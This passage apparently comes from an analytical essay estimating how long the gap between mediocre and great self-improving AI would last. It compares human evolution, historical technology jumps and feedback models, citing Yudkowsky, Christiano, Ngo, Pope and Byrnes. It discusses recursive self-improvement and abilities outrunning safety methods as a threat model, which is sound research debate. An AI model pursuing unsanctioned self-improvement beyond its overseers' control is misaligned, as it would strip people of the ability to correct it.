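The period is arguably longer. *Human dispersal into East Eurasia* dates the departure from Africa of the people who settled the rest of the world to around 60,000 years ago. They probably had much the same brains as people today, and they were already inventing tools and passing on what they knew. If the farmers of 10,000 years ago count as mediocre at improving their mental systems, there is little reason to exclude these earlier people.

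The next table shows how the gap changes with the period. The first two result columns use the proportional method, with 8.0 million years since the chimpanzee split and 600 million since the first nervous systems. The last two use the thinking-speed method.

| Period | Chimpanzee split | Nervous systems | 10,000 times human speed | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, 400 years | 31 hours | 25 minutes | 15 days | 3.5 hours |
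| Writing, 5,000 years | 16 days | 5 hours | 6 months | 44 hours |
| Farming, 10,000 years | 32 days | 10 hours | 1 year | 3.7 days |
| Leaving Africa, 60,000 years | 6 months | 2.6 days | 6 years | 22 days |

In every column, the longest gap is 150 times the shortest. Someone who thinks serious improvement began with science would cut Yudkowsky's month to just over a day without disputing the rest of his reasoning.

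### Counting people as well as years

All of these figures weight a century in which almost nobody did research the same as the last century, when millions did. Most people who have ever done research lived recently, so counting years may badly misstate how much work AI would have to repeat.

Suppose the world has ten million researchers and their number has doubled every 20 years. All the research ever done would then equal about 29 years of work by today's researchers. Ten million AI researchers, each working 10,000 times as fast as a human, would do the same work in about a day, compared with the uncorrected figure of a year at that speed.

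That result depends on having ten million copies of the AI. The researchers in this example have done about 290 million years of work in total. A single AI at 10,000 times human speed would need 29,000 years to do as much, and a million copies would need ten or eleven days. Correcting for population can therefore lengthen or shorten the gap, depending on how many copies the available computers can run.

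The calculation also assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Yudkowsky thinks this is badly wrong. He argues that science depends mainly on time, because discoveries have to build on earlier ones. His impression is that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the later period had far more scientists. He admits that he knows most of the fields only from a great distance.

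Yudkowsky also describes a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. The team played much better than its strongest members could have played alone, but Kasparov won after four months. According to a footnote, Kasparov read the team's discussions during the game, which weakens the example. If Yudkowsky is right about science, the number of years is a better guide than the number of researchers, and the correction for population should be small. However, he expects AI copies to work together more efficiently than people do, because one copy could pass a skill or a complete train of thought directly to another.

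The proportional method needs the correction for both human history and AI's history. Roughly nine in ten of all the people ever born were born in the last 10,000 years, so that period makes up nine-tenths of the history of *Homo sapiens* if one counts lives instead of years. Nine-tenths of AI's 70 years is more than six decades. But few people worked on AI in its early years, so those years should count for less. If the number of AI researchers has doubled every five years, all their work so far equals about seven years of work at today's numbers, and nine-tenths of that is six and a half years. Before the correction, the figure in the same row of the first table was 2.3 years.

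### How precise the answer can be

Either method can give a month, but that does not make the estimate more secure, because both make the same calculation. Each divides 10,000 years by a speedup that nobody has measured, and the result is a month if the speedup is 120,000. The proportional method replaces AI's thinking speed with the number of times faster AI has developed than evolution did, which is 120,000 for a run-up of 8.4 million years and an AI history of 70 years.

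Anyone using this arithmetic should choose a clock, and give a reason for it, before calculating the gap. Among the proportional clocks, the one that starts with nervous systems and the beginnings of AI is probably the easiest to defend. Even then, nervous systems may be 500 or 600 million years old, and AI might begin in 1956 or with the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943. Across those dates, a human period of 5,000 to 10,000 years gives a gap of 5 to 15 hours, and widening the period to between 400 and 60,000 years gives a gap of 25 minutes to three and a half days.

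The arithmetic gives at best an order of magnitude, and only if one has already accepted a particular conversion method and a fairly narrow human period. It can't show which method is right. With the thinking-speed method, distinguishing a gap of a month from a gap of a day requires knowing the mediocre system's speed to within a factor of about thirty, but Yudkowsky's two figures for fast minds, 10,000 and a million, differ by a factor of a hundred.

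## Whether human evolution is a fair guide to AI

Converting 10,000 years of human history into a month of AI progress makes sense only if AI is likely to develop somewhat as humans did. The main evidence that it might is the difference between people and chimpanzees. Their brains are very similar, but people have built nuclear plants and flown to the Moon, while chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts. In 2021 Yudkowsky roughly estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's technology but less than 10 per cent of its effect on the environment.

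He offered this as a counterexample to Christiano's premise that a slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much as a better one. If a few changes to an ape's brain had such large effects, a few changes to an AI might too.

### Chimpanzees and usefulness

Christiano had already answered this argument in *Takeoff Speeds*, where he wrote that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution never selected them for usefulness. A chimpanzee has to find food, win mates and handle rivals, and being good at designing technology or building up knowledge helps little with any of these. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at both, but that evolution didn't select because they brought no immediate benefit. When circumstances changed and these skills became advantageous, selection produced them quickly.

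On this account, evolution selects for reproductive success rather than usefulness, so reproductive success could change smoothly while usefulness rose suddenly. AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so they should find the changes that increase usefulness early, and usefulness should rise steadily. Christiano added that evolution cannot select skills in advance for their value to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains a lot.

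Yudkowsky replied that the leap is evidence about which designs are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. Natural selection added a fairly small number of genes to an animal already adapted to living like an ape. The resulting animal could do chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, which none of its ancestors had practised. So there must be small changes in design that bring very broad ability, and AI developers could come across one.

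Christiano and Yudkowsky could both be right. There may be a small change that has large effects, and developers may still find it early, in a system too weak to do much with it. Christiano expects general ability to appear first in AI weaker than humans. Yudkowsky called that "very plausibly true", but saw no reason why it should then take years for somebody to give the system a hundred times the computing power and get something far more capable.

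They also disagreed about what had changed in the brain. Christiano guessed that it was mostly size, since a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. He extrapolated from the effect of brain size among living people and put a chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the human average, or at an IQ of 40, which seemed about right to him. Yudkowsky doubted the comparison, because people with an IQ of 40 mostly have damaged brains rather than small ones. He also asked why elephants, whose brains weigh three to four times as much as ours, had not become intelligent first. Christiano answered that elephants need large brains to run large bodies, and that primates and birds were already unusually smart long before humans appeared.

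If Christiano is right about size, the human case is a weaker precedent for a sudden jump in AI, because developers already make their models larger and can see the effect of each increase. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be "a pretty different world". When pressed, he said his model required early humans to have better brain designs than dinosaurs, but depended less on a major new design between chimpanzees and humans.

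### The changing selection pressures argument

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave Christiano's reply this name in 2020 and examined it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He concentrated on culture, meaning language, imitation and teaching, because nearly all intellectual work builds on what other people have learned. He split the argument into two questions: whether there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He put the probability of a yes at 50 per cent for the first question and 30 per cent for the second.

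Ngo considered why no other species has advanced culture and gave each explanation a rough probability of being the most important.

| Explanation | Probability | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture isn't very useful to animals with weaker general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness may jump even if developers aim at it throughout |
| Evolution doesn't directly select for culture in such animals | 45% | Developers may avoid the jump, as Christiano expects |
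| Culture is too complex for such animals to acquire | 15% | New abilities may come quickly once AI has the skills they depend on |

Ngo supported the first explanation by citing work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95 per cent the chain is twice as long, and at 99 per cent it is ten times as long. A small, steady gain in accuracy can therefore make culture much more useful. A commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still rise smoothly. Ngo accepted that his point was only suggestive, but thought accuracy mattered more when skills depend on one another. For instance, someone copying a ten-step skill will get every step right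 35 per cent of the time at 90 per cent accuracy per step, and 60 per cent of the time at 95 per cent.

The second explanation has to account for altruism. Evolution might struggle to select for language because it needs both a speaker and a listener, and speakers may lie or get nothing in return. But many animals help one another despite similar obstacles, often starting with their relatives, and language could have begun the same way. Ngo still gave this explanation the highest probability because he could imagine people breeding chimpanzees for useful cultural skills within a few thousand years.

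He was more sceptical about AI developers. The field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*, and it could overlook something as important again. If a new idea matters more when developers have more computing power, finding it late will cause a bigger jump than finding it early. Developers may also be unable to train for the abilities they want. GPT-3, for example, was trained to predict text, and its other skills were by-products, much as the human ability to do science was a by-product of evolving to survive.

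Ngo's figures give Christiano's argument only a 15 per cent chance of holding if it needs a yes to both questions and the answers are independent. A commenter calculated this and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo replied that he was examining an answer to an answer to one argument among many, and that each step away from the main question makes the conclusion less relevant to it. The 30 per cent is also low partly because of the wording of the question. Developers can miss some simple changes without causing a jump if those changes are not very powerful.

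Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended Christiano in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it unusually fast. A graph of the student's skill at algebra would show a jump, but only because the student had been working on physics before. Shah thought that even developers who searched as crudely as evolution would make gradual progress, as long as they kept selecting AI systems for usefulness.

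Ngo suggested a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for whatever progress they make towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected this progress to be much more continuous than human history was, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting it to be about as abrupt. Nobody is going to run this experiment, and the history of one species can't settle their disagreement.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that the human leap in ability is at least weak evidence for sudden progress in AI. Evolution moves in small steps, so if ability rose quickly, some small changes must have produced large gains. A method that searches for the direction of fastest improvement should find such changes more often than one that searches for something else. A reply in the comments counters that evolution began selecting for intelligence late and then made continuous progress that was fast only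 by evolutionary standards.

The fossil record fits the reply fairly well. Hominid brains roughly tripled in size over three million years, or about 120,000 generations, an average increase of a thousandth of one per cent per generation. If there was a sudden jump, it was in what these brains could achieve, which stone tools and fossils record less directly.

### Pope's argument from culture

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that culture explains the leap in human abilities and that AI has no similar leap ahead of it. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad gain in AI's abilities that outruns the methods for keeping it safe. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what their brains have learned is lost when they die. Genes pass information to the next generation, but they change only once per generation.

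Pope assumes that a brain makes two small learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in their culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. Human brains had been improving steadily, and the improvement began to matter much more once people could pass on what they learned, so the speedup did not require a sudden improvement in brains.

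AI training does not waste learning on that scale. Developers spend most of their computing power on one large training run, instead of running billions of learning steps, deleting the result and making one small change to the design. They train new models from scratch, but each leading model uses far more computing power than the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only 11 per cent as much as the newest, so reusing their training perfectly would save little. Pope concludes that AI research has no untapped source of progress like the one culture opened up for humans.

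*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that this conclusion goes too far, because an event can still be evidence even when we understand its cause. If civilisation had developed through steady gains over millions of years, people would have more reason to expect steady progress in AI. Since it didn't, they must have at least a little less reason to expect it.

The response also compares AI that does AI research to people who find better ways to teach others, which Pope thinks is how humans made their leap. Pope accepts that such AI could cause a fast takeoff, with progress accelerating sharply around the time it contributes more than human researchers do. He expects a smaller jump than culture produced, because no new process many times faster than existing research would suddenly begin. The response questions this, since an AI that could do a researcher's job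 could do it at machine speed in many copies. If AI took over some jobs before others, the jump would be less abrupt but might still take only years.

AI may also have its own bottleneck. The response cites a point by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, that the language models of 2023 could not keep learning by themselves as people can. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, could keep learning board games by playing against itself. A language model that worked something out in one conversation had usually lost it by the next, which resembles the waste Pope describes in animals. If developers let every copy of a model keep what it learned and share it with the others, they might get a one-time gain after all, though its size is unknown.

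Pope's account of animals is too simple as well. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts and fish for termites by watching their mothers, and many birds learn their songs from adults. Animals therefore passed skills between generations long before there were humans. Humans may have added a culture in which each generation improves on what it copied. Nobody knows exactly how that started, so it is hard to tell whether AI has already been through the equivalent. Pope's argument is a reason not to expect AI to repeat a 100,000-fold gain, but it doesn't rule out a smaller gain from a different cause.

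### When culture overtook genes

Christiano thinks culture replaced genes as the main source of human progress once it became about as fast, and he applies the same rule to AI and its developers. Yudkowsky objected by asking when in hominid history human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. Archaeology can give an approximate answer. The dates below are rounded, and new finds regularly push the older ones back.

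| Development | Years ago | Time since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known stone tools, at Lomekwi in Kenya | 3.3 million | – |
| Oldowan tools, mostly simple flakes and cores | 2.6 million | 700,000 years |
| Acheulean handaxes | 1.8 million | 800,000 years |
| Middle Stone Age tools, made from carefully prepared cores | 300,000 | 1.5 million years |
| Widespread signs of modern behaviour, such as beads and engraved ochre | 100,000 | 200,000 years |
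| Farming | 11,000 | 90,000 years |
| Writing | 5,000 | 6,000 years |
| Industrial Revolution | 250 | 5,000 years |

Culture had clearly not overtaken genes in the handaxe period. Handaxes became finer, but their basic design lasted for more than a million years, while brains grew by about half. By the time of farming, culture was clearly ahead. People went from the first villages to cities and writing in 6,000 years, with brains no larger than those of their ancestors 100,000 years earlier.

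The crossing therefore probably came between 300,000 and 50,000 years ago. Brains had nearly reached their modern size by the start of that period, and tools and ornaments then began to change faster and vary more by region. Older beads, pigments and engravings from Africa make it more likely that behaviour changed gradually than in a sudden revolution about 50,000 years ago, as some archaeologists used to believe based largely on finds in Europe. A genetic change that improved language could still have been sudden, since it would leave no trace in the artefacts.

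The crossing took up to 250,000 years, or some 10,000 generations, which was slow for the people living through it. But that is only about 4 per cent of the time since the split from chimpanzees, so it may seem sharp compared with all of human evolution. Christiano's rule fits this record reasonably well, because culture was not thousands of times as fast as genes when it overtook them, and the most dramatic acceleration came tens of thousands of years later.

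That is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Pope's mechanism. Hominids passed on toolmaking for three million years, but for most of that time their culture did not advance 100,000 times as fast as their genes. Copying first had to become accurate enough, and groups large enough, for improvements to accumulate.

Brain volume and tool design have no common unit, which weakens the comparison. Measuring genetic change by diet or disease resistance instead would give a different date for the crossing. Wood, hides and speech also rarely survive, so culture may have changed earlier than stone tools indicate.

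In 2021 Christiano said that anyone watching would have seen brains changing fast millions of years ago and culture changing fast hundreds of thousands of years ago. Yudkowsky thought this was hindsight. He imagined a sensible forecaster 20,000 years ago pointing out that hominids could still eat only what their surroundings provided, and that their handaxes were unimpressive compared with a liver or a wasp's sting. Even if the transition was slow, an observer might not have recognised what it would lead to.

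### Advantages that hominids lacked

A hominid with a slightly better brain could pass that advantage only to its children, while developers can copy a trained AI onto every suitable chip they have. The birth canal and the food supply limited the size of hominid brains, but developers can make the next AI larger without facing those limits. These differences suggest that AI will improve faster than hominids did once it can do research.

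Yudkowsky also stressed that people can't read their own source code or make copies of themselves to experiment on. An AI can read and edit the program that trains it, but its abilities depend on billions of learned numbers. Ngo points out that even the researchers who train it can't interpret these numbers well. To improve itself substantially, it will probably have to design new training runs and wait for the results.

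Making an AI much larger takes spare chips. In Yudkowsky's example, developers add a hundred times as many. Christiano expects companies to be spending about as much as they can by then. If so, they would have to build most of those chips first. A system could still grow suddenly if its developer had been using far fewer chips than it could, or if a discovery let existing chips do much more.

The first AI with humanlike general ability may also start with skills that early humans didn't have. Yudkowsky noted that primates could not write code as well as Codex when they began to think deeply. Such an AI would not have to spend thousands of years inventing writing and mathematics before it could contribute to research.

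However, some of these advantages also make the mediocre stage more productive. A company can speed up its work by running thousands of copies of a mediocre AI researcher before it has a great one, and people can do the parts that the AI can't. Ngo mentions this as a reason why AI's economic value might grow smoothly, since an animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive, while an AI can be useful with large gaps in its abilities. AI may therefore improve faster than hominids did, but start contributing to progress at a lower level of ability.

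### What the human case says about timing

The human leap shows that broad ability can grow enormously without an equally large change in brain design. Anyone who had thought sharp gains in AI impossible should now find them more plausible. How much more plausible depends on how likely the leap would have been if intelligence normally improves smoothly, as Christiano pointed out in *Takeoff Speeds*. A small calculation shows how this works.

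Suppose someone thinks intelligence is equally likely to come in jumps or to improve smoothly. They also think that if it improves smoothly, evolution still had a one-in-three chance of producing a humanlike leap by changing what it selected for. Seeing the leap can then at most triple the odds in favour of jumps, which raises their probability from 50 to 75 per cent. If that chance was only one in ten, the probability could rise to 91 per cent. The disagreement over changing selection pressures is largely about how high this chance was. Yudkowsky answered that theories which explain away the few contradictory cases often deserve a low prior probability.

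Even the higher figure would not be enough to work out how long the gap lasts. A jump in ability could follow a gap of an hour if the next system needs only a small edit, or a year if it needs a new data centre. The speed of human progress depended on how long people took to grow up, how many of them there were and how accurately they copied one another, whereas AI progress depends on training time, computing power and the results of experiments.

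The response to Pope comes closer to a forecast by listing how long successive eras lasted. *Homo sapiens* has existed for hundreds of thousands of years, farming societies lasted for millennia, industrial civilisation for centuries and the information age for decades. A takeoff of a few years would continue the series, perhaps followed by a period of months. But people divide recent history more finely than the distant past, so almost any such list will show eras getting shorter. Even taken at face value, the pattern implies a period of years before any period of months.

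The archaeological record also gives no particular reason to start from farming, where Yudkowsky's 10,000 years begin. If making stone tools counts as mediocre improvement, the stage began 3.3 million years ago and has lasted about half the time since the human lineage split from chimpanzees.

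## Estimating the gap from when AI overtakes human researchers

Christiano estimated the gap from the pace of AI research rather than from evolution. He treated total progress as the sum of human and AI contributions. The human contribution is already large and grows fairly slowly. The AI contribution starts near zero but grows quickly, so it eventually equals the human contribution, at a point called the crossover. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom used the word a little more loosely, for the point where much of the effort to improve an AI comes from the AI itself.

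### Why AI should overtake people at a human pace

Until the crossover, people do most of the work of improving AI, so it approaches that point about as fast as human researchers can improve it. If AI's contribution has been doubling every year, it should still be doubling about once a year when it equals theirs, and then double faster as AI takes over more of the work.

In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its capability in ten seconds, rather than when doubling still took a year. A system that doubled every month would already be improving AI faster than people had, so AI would have overtaken them long before any system could double in ten seconds.

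Yudkowsky replied that he could not translate "is roughly as fast as the humans" into his own terms, because he expected strange prototypes that would be hard to compare with a research community. The complaint is fair, since adding the two contributions treats AI and people as interchangeable. Christiano doubted that they were. When he discussed the question again a week later with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said people and AI would probably achieve more together than AI could alone. The most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible was one in which the two contributions simply add up and AI has no effect on the physical economy beforehand.

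### From a doubling time to a gap

Suppose the gap starts when AI contributes a tenth as much as human researchers and ends when it contributes ten times as much. If the human contribution stays constant, research runs at 1.1 times its unaided speed at the start, twice that speed at the crossover and 11 times at the end. AI's contribution has to grow a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings. If each doubling takes a time *D*, then

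gap ≈ 6.6 × *D*.

| Doubling time *D* | From a tenth to the crossover | From a tenth to ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 4.6 days | 15 days | 1 month |
| 1 day | 3.3 days | about a week |
| 9 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |

Christiano guessed that *D* would be about a year. Yudkowsky never gave a value, but he said that twice as much hardware might bring advanced AI about three months closer. If doubling the hardware also doubled AI's contribution, *D* would be three months and the gap would be 20 months, far longer than the month he had suggested a week earlier. This conversion is crude, and he expected software to matter more relative to hardware as AI approached human-level generality.

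Assuming a constant *D* overstates the gap, because AI speeds up its own improvement once it does much of the research. If each doubling takes a year until the crossover and later doublings follow Christiano's halving schedule, AI takes 3.3 years to go from a tenth of the human contribution to matching it, and about 11 more months to reach ten times the human contribution. The total is 4.2 years.

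### What a one-day doubling would require

A gap of a week requires AI's contribution to double every day while people are still contributing more. AI can't provide most of that speed itself, because when it contributes a tenth as much as people do, it makes research only 10 per cent faster. So human researchers would have to double the usefulness of their AI every day, even though a single training run can take weeks.

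*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines generation time as the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes, and argues that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless generation time rapidly approaches zero. Steady daily doubling is less extreme, but generation time limits it too. To sustain it when designing, training and deploying a new system takes a week, each cycle has to make AI 128 times as useful. If a cycle takes three months, the multiple has 28 digits.

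A small gain in ability could also produce a large gain in usefulness. If a research project has 100 steps and one mistake ruins the result, an AI that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time successfully completes 0.6 per cent of its projects. At 99 per cent, it completes 37 per cent of them, about sixty times as many. But if developers need a year to make that improvement, the AI's contribution doubles only every two months, and at that rate the gap lasts 13 months. The rise would be more gradual if people checked the AI's work, because they could get useful results from the less reliable system.

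### Why a month-long takeoff should come first

Christiano argued that an AI able to take off in a month would arrive years before one that needs only a day, and so would take off first. He guessed that the time an AI needs to take off without human help halves each year. At that rate, it would take about five years to fall from a month to a day, and 13 years to fall from two years to two hours.

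His guess also determines which system finishes first. Waiting for a better system saves time only while the required takeoff time is falling by more than a day per day. If the required time halves every year, waiting stops saving time once it falls to about 1.4 years (one year divided by the natural logarithm of 2). A system that needs 1.4 years therefore finishes before any slower system that started earlier and any faster one that starts later. The required time would have to halve every three weeks for the first takeoff to last a month, and every 17 hours for it to last a day.

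This calculation assumes that somebody starts each system as soon as it exists. Christiano said that nobody was trying to build a self-improving AI in 2021 because it would have been uselessly slow. Developers might ignore a system that needs twenty years, but they would have good reason to run one that needs 1.4 years.

Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to take off in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours, but disputed whether it would come more than two years before. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the second conversation, traced the disagreement to how long the first AI able to take off would need. Everyone present accepted that GPT-3 would never take off, however long it ran, so its required time was infinite. On her account, Yudkowsky expected the required time to fall from infinity to something quite short, while Christiano expected it to fall to something long and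 then keep shrinking. If the first system that can take off needs only two hours, no system that needs a month will have come before it.

Christiano's argument can't rule this out, because it assumes the gradual decline. Yudkowsky also allowed for a longer transition. He told Christiano and colleagues that he could imagine "a very weird 2-year or 3-month period" with half-genius systems, though he doubted that anyone would let them build houses.

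### Prototypes, secrets and missing insights

Christiano's method fails if AI's contribution jumps instead of doubling steadily. If the contribution had been doubling every year, a system seven years ahead of the trend would raise it at once from a tenth of the human contribution to more than ten times the human contribution.

DeepMind's Go programs show that AI can make a jump of this size. Computer Go had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Christiano calculated that AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, or 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for extra hardware and for self-play, which exaggerates rating differences, he estimated that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of schedule. He had first estimated five years, but revised this after Yudkowsky questioned how he was measuring progress.

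Christiano's explanation was that very little money had gone into Go before a large laboratory took it up. He expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time AI could automate AI research, and big leads are harder to get in a field with many competitors. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

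Yudkowsky answered that a large total investment doesn't mean anyone has explored every path. The Wright brothers' budget was tiny compared with all the money going into vehicles. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's term "secrets" for things that people could find out but few yet know. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's forecast requires a world without secrets about AI, where nobody can put $1 billion into the decisive approach before anyone else has put in $100 million. Christiano thought such a hidden approach was unlikely, because a technique that helps with general problem-solving should also help with what companies already do with machine learning.

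The decisive approach might also be useless until someone finds a missing piece. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that works only after its developers learn about batch normalisation, which makes a neural network easier to train by rescaling the signals inside it. Christiano said this happens all the time to individual projects, but rarely to the best system in a field, whose developers have already found the easy improvements. His answer is more convincing for a technique that anyone can add to an existing model than for a design nobody has thought of.

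### Unused computing power and sudden permission

Developers can also cause a jump by giving an AI far more chips. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, the same as the whole gap in the table. Suppose a laboratory used 1 per cent of its chips to run AI researchers, and research output rose in proportion to the number of copies. The AI contribution could then go from a tenth of the human contribution to ten times it as soon as the laboratory reassigned the rest of its chips.

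In practice it would gain less. The new researchers would have no chips left for experiments, and a hundred copies with the same ideas don't make a hundred times as much progress. A better algorithm could avoid the first problem by letting each existing chip do more. The chance of a jump therefore depends on how much computing power is idle or badly used just before the crossover. Christiano mentioned a slower version, in which human investment surges near the end, for example if work on self-improvement went from a few individuals to Google spending $10 billion over a few years. That would shorten his one-year doubling time without any jump in AI itself.

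He conceded that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or couldn't, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. Suppose a ban begins when AI could contribute a tenth as much as human researchers, and AI keeps improving in other uses, so that what it could contribute doubles every year. When the ban ends ten years later, AI could contribute about a hundred times as much as human researchers. Relaxing the ban gradually would bring back some of the intermediate stages. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that people increasingly use AI in AI research, so a hard takeoff of this kind would now probably require a new restriction, or a laboratory that holds back a much better model.

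### How often other technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, is the closest thing to a test of the assumption that technology improves smoothly. The researchers took 38 trends, such as the speed of travel across the Atlantic and the height of the tallest building, and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. Twelve, or 32 per cent, had one of at least a hundred years that clearly departed from the earlier trend. Ten events caused these larger jumps.

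The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32 per cent is a loose upper limit for technology in general. Even so, Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps were more common than she had thought.

Progress in AI is hard to measure in centuries, because a slow field might not double its performance in a hundred years. The next table converts eight of the ten events into doublings, for comparison with the AI gap of 6.6 doublings.

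| Event | Change | Multiple | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height, from 13 to 62.5 metres | 5 | 2.3 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Weight of the largest ship | 5 | 2.3 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send 140 characters, from over a week to about 4 hours | over 40 | over 5 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude, from about 1 to 25 miles | 25 | 4.6 |
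| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed | 4 | 2 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power relative to the same weight of TNT, from about 2 to 4,500 times | 2,250 | 11 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Crossing speed, from 288 to about 10,000 knots | 35 | 5.1 |
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature, from about 30 to 90 kelvin | 3 | 1.6 |

Of these eight, only nuclear weapons would have skipped the whole gap, though a second telegraph cable in 1866 may have done so too, since it was so fast that the first looks almost insignificant on the same graph. A jump like that of the first transatlantic flight would remove two doublings, leaving four and a half years if each doubling takes a year. The most common kind of historical jump would therefore shorten Christiano's gap considerably, but not to a month.

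Jumps also tend to accompany faster growth. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the superconductor discovery, the record temperature rose about 14 times as fast as before. If *D* fell by the same factor, from a year to 26 days, the whole gap would last less than six months.

Turning the survey into a probability is harder. The average trend had 0.001 large, clear jumps per year, which suggests a less than 1 per cent chance of one during a gap of 6.6 years. But many of the trends cover centuries in which very little happened. Such jumps account for 14 per cent of all the improvement in an average trend. This share is probably the better starting point, because the question is whether AI will make a particular stretch of progress in one step.

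Jumps were also more common in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, which had 4.6 per trend compared with 0.7 for everything else. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in power for their weight, but not clearly in destruction per dollar. This gives some support to Christiano, who expects smooth progress in whatever people are paying for. AI's contribution to research is more like destruction per dollar than the size of a ship. Neither of the survey's two AI trends had a jump of ten years. AlexNet, a neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, and chess programs improved so steadily that being four years ahead in 2008 stands out. AI Impacts did not include Go among the 38 trends.

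Aeroplanes are the best historical exception to the rule that a new technology moves at about the same pace as the old one when it overtakes it. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. On speed alone, aeroplanes should have overtaken ships within a few years, but they couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic until 1919, when they were four times as fast. AI might similarly be much faster than human researchers when it overtakes them if it became very good at most parts of research but couldn't complete a project until it acquired one last skill. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an AI that does half a project still saves someone time, while an aeroplane that can fly only halfway across the Atlantic can't get any passengers to the other side.

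### Byrnes's case for a new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the crossover will never come from large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. He expects a different kind, closer to the human brain, to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent after at most about 30 person-years of further research. Thirty people could do that in a year, or 300 in about five weeks if they could divide the work perfectly. Byrnes doesn't think the system would have to improve itself during that time.

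Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a largely uniform learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million units. People with the same brain design, specified by a fairly small genome, invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack and researchers haven't discovered. He guesses that once they discover it, a computer with a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch.

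We can't tell from an idea's simplicity how much work lies between its first useful version and its best one. Engineers can describe the core of a language model in a few dozen pages, yet it took years of research to make these models as capable as they are. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier are rare in technologies with enormous potential profits. He offers a few examples, including Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

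He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to solve despite a $1 million prize, and doubts that spending billions would necessarily have solved it. But if a simple core of intelligence does exist, language models may help researchers find it, so AI might already be contributing heavily to research before the new kind of AI arrives, as Christiano expects. Byrnes anticipates this objection and predicts that language models will be research tools much like search engines and software libraries. He is mainly concerned with what happens after the change, whoever discovers it.

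The strongest reply applies Christiano's argument to the new kind of AI. Before anyone can train a superintelligence on one graphics card, somebody should have a version that needs a thousand times as much computing power, and large companies have far more than a thousand chips. This inefficient version would come ten years earlier if the method's efficiency doubles every year, and still two and a half years earlier if it doubles every three months. Developers could also benefit from an early version by combining it with language models before it worked well alone.

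Byrnes could still be right if the last few ideas account for nearly all of the improvement. The gap might then last years and still give people little useful warning, because the mediocre self-improvers would be language models and the great one would be a different kind of machine that people had studied for only a few weeks.

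## Estimating the gap with models of feedback

In a commentary published with Christiano, Yudkowsky argues for a short gap without relying on evolution, by comparing self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. A reactor behaves very differently at multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. If self-improvement does too, a small change in design could turn a mediocre self-improver into a great one.

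The comparison is right about where the two processes end up, but it leaves out how long they take to get there. Estimating that time requires a model of feedback, and several were published for this purpose in 2025 and 2026.

### On either side of 1

Suppose people make one unit of improvement to an AI, which then finds another *k* units by itself. Those lead to *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is

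1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

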